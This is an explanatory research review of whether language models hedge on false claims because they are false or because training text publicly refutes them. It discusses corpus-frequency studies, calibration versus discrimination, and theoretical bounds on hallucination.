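# Do language models hedge on false claims, or only on claims that have been publicly refuted?

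## The question, and what would count as an answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous body of human writing. If someone asks such a chatbot whether people use only ten percent of their brains, the reply usually includes a correction or a caveat. The model could be responding to the falsity of the claim, or only to the many refutations in the text it learned from. A famous myth cannot distinguish these explanations, because it is both false and widely refuted.

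The difference matters for false claims that nobody has publicly refuted, such as a wrong date in a local history or a made-up statistic in a trade magazine. If hedging depends on public refutation, chatbots will pass these claims on without any warning.

A hedge is wording that lowers the commitment of a statement, such as "possibly", "there is no good evidence that", or a stated probability below certainty. We also count a flat denial ("that is a myth") as a hedge, since it too warns the reader. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to answer or gives no verdict. We count refusals separately because a model can refuse for reasons unrelated to truth.

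A claim's truth is separate from whether it has been publicly refuted, as the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory shows. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) recounts that Facebook treated the claim as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it, then allowed them again on 27 May 2021, when the hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention. The truth about the virus's origin did not change in those thirteen months, but what people wrote about it did, and models learn from that writing.

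### How a model learns, and where a hedge can come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a program goes through the training text and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word). The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any passage. The training text ends at some date, called the training cutoff, and the model has learned little or nothing about later events.

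No step in this procedure labels a sentence as true or false. The model picks up the errors and outdated information in the text along with the knowledge, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretraining pushes a model toward some falsehoods even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the regularities of spelling from examples, but birthdays have no such regularities, so for each person 364 wrong dates look as good as the right one.

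Documents that mention the famous false claim that people use only ten percent of their brains very often go on to call it a myth, and a model learns that continuation in pretraining like any other. If a local history gives a wrong date, no document corrects it, so the model has no such continuation to learn.

The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into something that answers questions. In the common recipe, as *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes it, developers first train the model on good example answers. They then collect human judgments about which answers are better and train a separate "reward model" to predict those judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever earns reward, to move the chatbot toward answers the reward model scores highly. The essay argues that this procedure favors assertion because raters mark down replies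 that refuse or admit uncertainty. According to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), standard training on tasks with checkable answers similarly gives an abstention no advantage over a wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy scores also favor guessing, since a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points from a guess and gets zero for "I don't know".

That alone would produce chatbots that hardly hedge at all. But post-training also reduces some errors copied from the training text. Among these, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) singles out common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which are exactly the falsehoods with many refutations. This is only mild evidence that hedging depends on public refutation, because they are also the falsehoods that researchers think to test.

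A hedge can therefore have several origins. One is imitation, where the model reproduces caveats found in text about the topic. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found that, on question-and-answer websites in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty were more common in answers and expressions of certainty were more common in questions. They suggest that models may mimic these patterns rather than report real uncertainty.

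Hedging can also come from uncertainty inside the model. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure this uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradict the original one. They compare the result with the decisiveness of the wording, defined as the probability a reader would give the claim from the reply alone. If a model's answers often contradict each other but its wording is firm, it has failed to hedge where it had grounds to. This measure is useful, but it doesn't show why a model is certain or uncertain, and a model's consistent answers may all repeat the same unrefuted falsehood.

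The remaining origins are a rule about the topic, learned in post-training, and material that the chatbot finds on the web while answering.

### The two hypotheses

Stated exactly, the competing ideas are these:

- The refutation hypothesis: among claims with the same truth value, the probability of a hedge rises with refutation frequency, meaning the number of training documents that say the claim is false.
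- The falsity hypothesis: among claims with the same refutation frequency, the probability of a hedge is higher for false claims than for true ones.

Both can hold at once. The worrying case is the one where the refutation hypothesis holds and the falsity hypothesis fails.

Although a model learns about the world only through text, a claim's falsity could still have an effect of its own through inference. Suppose a web page states that an engineer designed a bridge that opened in 1850, and other pages give the engineer's year of birth as 1861. Nobody has refuted the claim about the bridge, but it conflicts with the recorded birth year, and a model that has learned that year might respond to the conflict. If a test used only falsehoods that conflict with nothing on record, such as a wrong birthday, the result would be bound to count against the falsity hypothesis, since no human reader could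 spot them either. A fair test set needs unrefuted falsehoods that a well-read person could work out to be false.

### Rival causes

Five other things could produce caveats in the same places.

Assertion frequency, the number of training documents that state a claim as true, is probably the most troublesome confounder. A model might hedge on a claim just because the claim was rare in its training text. Famous falsehoods have many assertions and many refutations, while unrefuted ones tend to have few of either. So rarity could increase hedging on the claims where the refutation hypothesis predicts little, and the two effects would partly cancel.

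Implausible content could also cause hedging. Many famous falsehoods are outlandish, and a model could hedge on a claim about microchips in vaccines because the claim resembles nothing in ordinary medical writing, even if no one had publicly refuted it.

Wording gives cues too. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a widely used test, around questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) took the current version, which has 790 pairs of one true and one false answer, and computed six surface features of each answer, such as its length and its counts of negations and hedging words. A simple classifier that used only these features, without the question, picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Most of its predictive power came from negation. They point out that a negative answer is often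 appropriate when the question concerns a misconception. That seems right, and it makes the problem worse here because the true answers in such a test read like refutations. The user's wording can matter as well, because training on human feedback also makes models inclined to agree with the user.

Another possible explanation is that post-training may teach a model to attach a caveat to any claim about medicine or elections, true or false, and famous falsehoods cluster in those topics. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, distinguish refusing harmful requests from abstaining for lack of knowledge, and they note that a model can fail to abstain even when it has internal signals that a question has no answer. One model can show both kinds of reluctance. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 for verdicts on claims, and it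 labeled nearly half of them "Not Enough Evidence". When they asked it to write documents supporting claims, it sometimes refused for claims it apparently classed as false. A study that grouped the missing verdicts with the refusals to write would confuse a lack of knowledge with a reluctance to help.

Finally, a chatbot with web search can find a refutation that its training text never contained, so its caveats are weak evidence about what the model learned in training. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, evidence on about 2,500 fact-checked claims, first using only pages they could date to before the claim and then allowing later pages too. The later pages raised accuracy by 6.3 points. Part of that gain came from having any evidence at all, and the gain was 3.1 points among claims that already had some earlier evidence.

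Researchers can control for the last three rival explanations in the study design by putting every claim into the same sentence frame, spreading true and false claims evenly across topics, and switching off the model's search. Assertion frequency and plausibility are harder to equalize, so researchers have to account for them in the analysis.

### Four kinds of claim

Crossing truth with refutation gives four kinds of claim, and the hypotheses disagree about only two of them.

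| Kind of claim | Example | Hedging if only refutations matter | Hedging if only falsity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, much refuted | People use only ten percent of their brains | Frequent | Frequent |
| False, little refuted | A wrong opening date for a small-town library | Rare | Frequent, if other facts expose the error |
| True, much refuted | Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 | Frequent | Rare |
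| True, little refuted | The right opening date for that library | Rare | Rare |

True claims that many people have denied are the neglected part of this table. Refutation frequency counts denials whether or not the deniers are right, so the Moon landing has a high count because many people call it a hoax. It is an imperfect test case, because far more documents affirm the landing than deny it. Better cases would be truths that most writers of some period rejected. Continental drift before the 1960s is one, though a researcher would need a model trained only on text from that time.

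A benchmark drawn from fact-checking sites has mostly claims of the first and last kinds, because a falsehood enters the collection only after somebody publishes an article refuting it. Each false item has usually been refuted many times, since fact-checkers prefer claims that have already spread. A larger benchmark of the same type does not help, because its false items would all have been refuted too.

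Lu and Setiawan similarly argue that a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish reasoning about a claim from remembering how the events turned out. They had Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 fact-checked claims without evidence, then hid the names of people, places and so on and asked again. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%, while the share of false claims that it rejected rose from 85% to 94%. GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates nearly all the claims, accepted more of the true claims after the same change. So Qwen's acceptance of true claims rested largely on recognizing the events. It could reject false claims without recognizing them, because it mostly answered "False" once the names were hidden. Since 68% of the claims are false, answering "False" by default scores well and could be mistaken for sensitivity to falsehood.

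### A regression that would separate the causes

With claims of all four kinds in hand, a researcher could fit the following equation:

log-odds of a hedge = b₀ + b_F · F + b_R · log(1 + R) + b_A · log(1 + A) + b_P · P

F is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. R is the number of training documents that refute the claim, A is the number that assert it, and P is a plausibility rating from readers who have not looked the claim up. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Using log-odds keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The counts enter as logarithms because going from one refutation to ten presumably matters more than going from 1,001 to 1,010, and the added 1 allows for claims with no refutations.

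The coefficient b_R then measures how hedging changes with refutations when truth, assertions and plausibility stay fixed, and b_F measures how it changes with falsity when the other three stay fixed. A positive b_R with b_F near zero would be the worrying case. If the data came from a fact-checking benchmark, F and R would rise and fall together, so the equation could not separate their effects.

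Each control is there for a causal reason. Falsehoods attract refutations because they are false, so a raw comparison of true and false claims includes the effect of the refutations. Popular claims attract both assertions and refutations, so without controlling for A, R would partly measure popularity. If a model detects unrefuted falsehoods because they fit badly with other facts, falsity may have its effect through low plausibility (P), and controlling for P would remove some of the effect the researcher wants to find. It is therefore sensible to fit the equation with and without P and report both results.

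Nobody seems to have run this regression on a model's hedges. The closest earlier work is on factual answers. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with whatever place appears most often alongside his name. A correlation between counts and answers would not settle that, since real events influence both. The cleanest test is to retrain the model on altered text, but this is very expensive. They instead drew a causal diagram, compared cases that matched on the confounding factors, and averaged over those factors. Across 32 models, they found that such counts had significant effects on the answers. The same approach would suit refutations, but, as in the original study, the estimate could be wrong if the list of confounders is incomplete.

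### A worked example

A hypothetical model might hedge on 90 of 100 famous falsehoods, 15 of 100 unrefuted falsehoods and 10 of 100 truths with few refutations.

A researcher whose benchmark comes from fact-checking sites tests only famous falsehoods and truths. The model hedges on 90% of the falsehoods and 10% of the truths, so the obvious conclusion is that it hedges on false claims. A researcher who instead tests falsehoods that have not been publicly refuted finds hedging rates of 15% for the falsehoods and 10% for the truths, and would conclude that the model hardly hedges on false claims.

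The log-odds of hedging are −2.20 for truths, −1.73 for unrefuted falsehoods and 2.20 for famous falsehoods. They rise by 0.46 from truths to unrefuted falsehoods, and by another 3.93 from unrefuted to famous falsehoods. Only about a tenth of the benchmark's gap between truths and famous falsehoods is therefore associated with falsity alone. The rest is associated with refutation, provided the two sets of falsehoods match on topic, plausibility and how often they are asserted. If they don't match, those differences may explain part of it.

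With 100 claims in each group, the 95% interval for the five-point difference runs from about −4 to +14 points, so falsity may have no effect on hedging. A study would need roughly 700 claims per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

The example also yields a prediction for true claims that many people have denied. If refutations account for the whole 3.93 and work the same way on true claims, the model should hedge on about 85% of true claims with as many refutations as the famous falsehoods, other things being equal. If it hedged on 12% instead, neither refutation nor falsity would be enough alone, and the equation would need an extra term for their combination.

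### Why calibration does not settle the matter

Much research on whether models "know what they know" reports calibration, but a well-calibrated model may still fail to hedge on false claims that haven't been publicly refuted.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that a fraction p of the predictions a model makes with confidence p are correct. Confidence can be measured from the probabilities the model computes for its words, from a number it states when asked (verbalized confidence), or from behavior such as hedging and refusing. These measures can disagree, so a study has to specify which one it used. The paper also reports that post-training tends to harm calibration even when it improves accuracy.

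Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are unrefuted falsehoods. Its calibration is perfect, because 90% of the claims are true. But every comparison between a truth and a falsehood is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence figures don't help a reader find the falsehoods.

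Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6, and add that a model that hedges uniformly provides no signal. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the reverse failure, in which a model always ranks the right answer above the wrong one but is far too confident in both.

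AUROC is the more relevant measure here, but a single figure for a mixed set of claims can mislead too. If we add 100 famous falsehoods to the example and the model gives each of them 0% confidence, calibration is still perfect and the AUROC rises to 0.75, because half the comparisons are now clear wins and half are still ties. Yona and colleagues find that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Those values are for models' own answers rather than claims put to them, so the match doesn't show that real models behave like the one in the example. But the example shows that a model can have a respectable AUROC while being completely unable to tell unrefuted falsehoods from true claims. To detect this, a researcher would have to compute AUROC separately for the two sets, which in this example would give 1.0 for the famous falsehoods and 0.5 for the unrefuted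 ones.

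## How often a fact appears in training text, and how often models get it right

To test the refutation hypothesis, researchers need to count how often training text asserts a claim and how often it refutes it. They have counted assertions since about 2022, nearly always of true facts, and have found that a model's accuracy depends heavily on how often a fact appears. They have studied refutations much less, but the work on assertions provides the counting methods and shows how much rarity alone affects accuracy.

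### Counting relevant documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, in this case Dante and Florence. A plain text search confuses people and places that share a name, so they processed 2.1 terabytes of text with an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a text to an entry in a database.

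A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. To see how often this happens, the team read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% or so contained nothing relevant. The method also ignores what a document says about the pair, so a page arguing that Dante was not born in Florence would add one to the count.

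Even these rough counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Human annotators, who had the background text in front of them, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure facts aren't harder in themselves.

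To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, the team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice on C4, a large collection of web pages. Before the second run, they chose 100 questions from each range of document counts (one to ten, ten to a hundred and so on) and deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30% of C4. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that made it only slightly worse in general, so it probably doesn't explain the sharp drop. Researchers could test refutations the same way, by deleting every page that calls a claim a myth, retraining the model and checking whether the caveats disappear.

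Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to collect, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they wrote from database entries. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model got about 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Extra size helped mainly on questions about popular subjects.

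For some types of question, accuracy didn't depend on popularity. When the question asked for a country, models did well on obscure subjects too, often by guessing from clues such as the subject's name. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes another shortcut. A model can often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the one with more mentions in training text, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. A right answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the fact.

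### Recent work on open corpora

The companies behind the leading chatbots keep their training text private, so recent studies use smaller models with public training text. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) used nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. For each of about 14,000 questions, the researchers retrieved the 100 best-matching pages with a search engine and kept those that contained the answer's exact wording. They then had another language model check whether each matching passage answered the question.

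That check removes pages that contain the answer only by coincidence. For example, one question is whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, and the test's official answer is Rihanna. A retrieved page contained her name, but only in a list of stars who had worked with Icelandic musicians. In one of the two question sets, the check reduced the share of questions with a supporting page from 73.9% to 66.2%.

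The team grouped the questions by number of verified pages (1–5, 6–20, 21–50, and 51 or more). In the models with about two billion parameters, closed-book accuracy (without search or supplied documents) more than doubled from the first group to the last. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got almost everything wrong in every group. On questions with no verified page, one of the larger models scored only 0.8% on one question set and 1.5% on the other, which suggests the method for finding pages missed few that mattered.

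In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested copies of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved during its training. They asked about 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in the model's training corpus, Dolma, that mention both a fact's subject and its object. In the final copy, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a right answer was 0.93.

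Individual answers are harder to predict. For English, the best simple rule was to expect a right answer whenever at least 108 documents mention the pair, which was correct for 82% of the facts. Always expecting a right answer would do nearly as well, because OLMo gets about 80% of the English facts right. In other languages, OLMo often answered correctly despite low counts, including for 384 facts in Catalan. Liu and colleagues trace these successes mainly to English documents about the same facts. A researcher counting refutations for a question in Catalan might therefore have to count English ones too.

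*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that writers refer to the same thing in many ways. An article about the quarterback Josh Allen may call his team "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", while "Buffalo" elsewhere means the city. The researchers labeled such mentions throughout English Wikipedia and trained 12 small models on the text. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved by these labels were relevant, compared with as few as 27% for searches by name. Their best models answered only 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Frequent facts were also harder to override by putting a different answer in the prompt. If the same applies to falsehoods, a user's correction will have the least effect on those repeated most in training text.

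*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts individual sentences that probably express a fact, which should exclude many documents that mention both names in the fact but in unrelated places. This method can still count denials, because a sentence that denies a fact usually contains the same names as one that asserts it.

### Why a base model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated base model (one that has only been pretrained) must state falsehoods at a certain rate. The proof assumes error-free training text and covers only facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

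1. Some true facts never appear in the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose ten documents each give one birthday: five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give those of two private individuals. Take away any one document and ask whether its fact is missing from the other nine. That is so only for the two private individuals, whose birthdays appear once. So the Good-Turing estimate is that the next document has a 2 in 10 chance of giving a birthday that is not in the collection.

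2. A calibrated model has to reflect this. If about 20% of new documents would state an unseen birthday, the model must give unseen birthdays about 20% of its probability when it writes such statements. Otherwise its probabilities would not match the text it is supposed to predict.

3. The model can't tell which of the unseen birthdays are true, and wrong dates far outnumber right ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

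The rate of falsehoods is therefore at least about equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus an allowance for any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and answers, including training text in which some answers are "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, their bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

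Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million examples, each giving a person's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only example about that person. Then s is 0.20, 2/E is 2/364 or about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero and the error rate is at least 18%. A companion result shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate of about 20.1% or less, so the bound is fairly tight. With one million examples and the same s, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to under 8%.

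The errors in this bound concern people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. Birthdays that appear once only help to estimate how many such people there are. The bound would still hold if a model memorized every birthday that appears once, so it does not imply that models get once-mentioned facts wrong.

The theorem also covers only falsehoods that a model invents, because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. If a local history prints a wrong date and the model repeats it, the theorem doesn't apply. Kalai and colleagues discuss such copied errors as "garbage in, garbage out", but they prove nothing about them. So the theorem can't show whether a model will hedge on an unrefuted falsehood in its training text.

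Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), found that how closely real models follow the bound varied a lot with the type and size of model and with the data, so they rely only on the general direction of the relationship. The bound also requires that all unseen statements be about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough.

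In some fields, some unseen statements are clearly more likely to be true than others. For *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models on materials science and gene regulation, varying the share of facts that appeared once. Models trained on a larger share of these facts made more discoveries, defined as exact matches with results that postdated the models' knowledge. A model can therefore sometimes find an unseen truth among many falsehoods if the field has enough structure. This is mildly encouraging for the falsity hypothesis, which requires models to infer what is not stated in any document, but it doesn't extend to facts without such structure, such as a library's opening date.

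A finished chatbot can avoid stating falsehoods despite the bound. As Kalai and colleagues note, a program that looked up answers in a correct, fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Such a program would not be a calibrated model of language, but post-training need not preserve calibration. Whether a chatbot admits ignorance depends largely on what its developers reward.

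### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame accuracy scores, which reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives an otherwise fair answer that contains invented details.

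Under one proposed scoring rule, each question includes a stated confidence threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. If it is 95% sure, its expected score is half a point, so it should answer.

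When a test asks about a popular myth, a model earns full marks for calling it a myth and nothing for answering "I'm not sure." Ordinary grading therefore discourages expressions of uncertainty but rewards denials, which a model can learn from published refutations. If benchmark scores shape post-training as much as Kalai and colleagues think, chatbots should end up good at denying famous falsehoods and reluctant to express doubt about obscure ones.

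Confidence thresholds would help a model with facts that rarely appear in its training text, but probably not with a falsehood that fifty documents repeat and none contradicts, because the model's confidence in it would be high.

### Whether uncertainty rises as facts get rarer

Rarity is one of the rival explanations for hedging, and several studies have looked at whether it makes models less certain.

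The best-controlled evidence comes from *COMPARISONQA*, for which Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 283,000 multiple-choice questions that each apply to two things of the same kind, such as a famous university and an obscure one. Because the wording stays the same, the two versions should be about equally hard apart from the subject's fame. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, got 93.9% right for the famous subjects and 85.8% for the obscure ones. Its average stated uncertainty rose from 14.2 to 31.0. Uncertainty rose for every model they tested, although they used internal probabilities instead of stated uncertainty for the models that gave them access. They classed subjects as famous or obscure by the number of links in a database called DBpedia, which is only a rough guide to how often training text mentions them.

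In a second round, they measured the model's uncertainty about a statement made by combining a question with its correct answer, and combined this with whether the model had chosen that answer. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.6% to 65.1% on famous subjects and from 61.0% to 43.7% on obscure ones. The model had picked many right answers about obscure subjects without being confident that they were true, so some doubt about rare claims is unrelated to whether they are false.

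A model's average uncertainty can rise without the model being able to identify its own errors. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) compares systems that search for documents when a model appears to need them. Two of these systems, DRAGIN and FLARE, use the model's internal uncertainty signals to trigger searches. On questions about entities mentioned at most ten times in the training text, they ran searches but did hardly better than the model without search. A system that triggered searches based on corpus counts scored 10 to 17 points higher than the model alone. The internal signals worked better for entities with 11 to 1,000 mentions.

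Above 1,000 mentions, the systems that relied on internal signals got worse again, probably because the models' confidence was so high that no search began even when they were writing something false. This suggests that models may also handle false anecdotes about famous people badly, since the name is familiar but the claim may have no refutations.

Models may not hedge even when their internal activity contains a signal that could be used to prompt a hedge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on known, unknown and invented entities. Patterns of internal activity separated known entities from unknown ones at every model size, but the models together produced only two refusals and one hedge. The same patterns did not show whether a model had a particular fact right, so they would be of little use in detecting a false claim about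 a familiar person.

Some evidence also goes against a simple link between exposure and confidence. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested models on questions about causes, some built from their training text and some from newer text. Several models were about equally uncertain on both, and close to guessing among the four options. Training on a text apparently isn't enough to make a model confident about what it says, which fits the finding that accuracy rises as a fact appears in tens or hundreds of documents.

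The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that models often give fluent but wrong answers about rare topics, though post-training can teach them to hedge or abstain on obscure questions. So how much a chatbot hedges on rare claims probably depends a good deal on its developer.

### Counting refutations as well as assertions

Almost all of these studies start with a true answer and count the documents that mention it. Such counts are a poor guide to how models treat false claims, because a false claim about two familiar things can get a high count even if no document asserts it. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) shows this with a check of 700 sentences: 19% were incorrect among those whose entities appeared together at least 20 times in the corpus, and 24% were correct among those whose entities never did.

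Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated how many documents support and how many oppose each of 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. They searched three open corpora for documents in which a claim's two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appear within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o then classified up to 100 of these documents per claim as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither, and they scaled the results up to the whole corpus.

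When four general-purpose models were asked directly whether there was any evidence for one of the claims, they denied the claim in 85% of replies and supported it in 10%. When the question was worded as if the claim were true ("How does X cause Y?"), denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%. The training text was the same in both cases, so refutations in that text do not guarantee that a model will add a caveat.

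Differences between claims are more informative. Jia and colleagues report how many documents support a claim and what share they make up of the documents that take a side, so we can calculate how many oppose it. The table gives the results for four claims in Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo.

| Claim | Supporting documents | Supporting share | Opposing documents | Did OLMo deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
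| Chelation therapy treats cancer | 780 | 20% | about 3,100 | Yes |
| Fluoridated water raises cancer risk | 5,000 | 61% | about 3,200 | No |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 4% | about 7,900 | Yes |
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 330 | 66% | about 170 | No |

The claims about chelation and fluoride have nearly the same number of opposing documents, but OLMo denied only the one with much less support. The claims about microchips and magnets have equal support, and OLMo denied only the one with much more opposition. Jia and colleagues class all four claims as unsupported, so falsity alone can't explain the difference. OLMo's replies seem to have followed the balance between refutations and assertions. Across the claims, Jia and colleagues also found that the share of documents supporting a claim predicted false replies better than the number of supporting documents did, both for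 OLMo and for Alpaca, another small model.

This is the most direct evidence so far for the refutation hypothesis, but it covers only four claims and one 7-billion-parameter model. It can't rule out other causes, and plausibility is an obvious one, since microchips in vaccines sound far less plausible than magnets for sore joints. The document counts are also extrapolated from small samples.

Jia and colleagues made a similar count for a true claim, that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. Of the documents in Dolma that either support or oppose the claim, 17% oppose it. Testing models on claims like this could show whether they also hedge on truths that many people deny.

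Two studies of political opinion use a similar method. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares documents for and against eight policy issues with the views that models express. For an OLMo base model, the correlation was 0.92 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.99). *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) measures the stance that documents in five open corpora take on 32 US Supreme Court cases and compares it with models' leanings. The first study suggests that the balance of opinion in training text can carry over to a model, but neither can test the falsity hypothesis, because policy preferences are not true or false in the way that birthdays are.

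Researchers can hold both counts fixed by building the training text themselves. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) does this with mathematical problems that each appear once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. For ordinary claims, the tools for a larger count already exist. Gu and colleagues had a language model check whether a passage answers a question, and a researcher could also have it check whether the passage denies a claim. Claims with few refutations might be even easier to study, since a person could read every relevant document.

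Such counts would be most valuable for the leading chatbots, whose training text is private. An open corpus might serve as a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. The balance of support and opposition may differ more between corpora. Jia and colleagues examined the claim that MMS, a bleach sold as a cure, treats autism. They found that the share of supporting documents was 6% in Dolma and 58% in C4, though they estimated that C4 contained only eight supporting documents.

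## What caveats and refusals respond to

Models hedge at similar rates on their wrong and right answers. The rates would differ much more if models hedged on claims because the claims were false. Researchers have therefore looked in training text and in models' internal activity for other things that might influence hedges, stated confidence and refusals.

### How well hedges mark errors

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Fifty-nine questions were trivia, 49 came from exams in geography, medicine and law, and 34 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions. The models were instructed only to answer accurately and concisely, so any hedge was spontaneous. Each question also had a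 version with its subject removed, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" for a question about Geronimo's tribe.

The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. But hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was low because in about 70% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, either both answers had a hedge or neither did. Only the wrong answer had a hedge in 22% of pairs, and only the right answer did in the other 8%.

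The raters defined hedges narrowly. They counted "I think" and "might" but grouped "likely" with plain statements, so more than a quarter of the wrong answers probably had some softening. The raters agreed only moderately at first, and had to reread the definitions and score the wording again.

Some wrong answers in this study will be popular misconceptions and others inventions, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily an unrefuted falsehood either. Fourteen of the exam questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Sadi and colleagues have published every response with its labels, so another researcher could compare hedging on the TruthfulQA questions with hedging on the rest.

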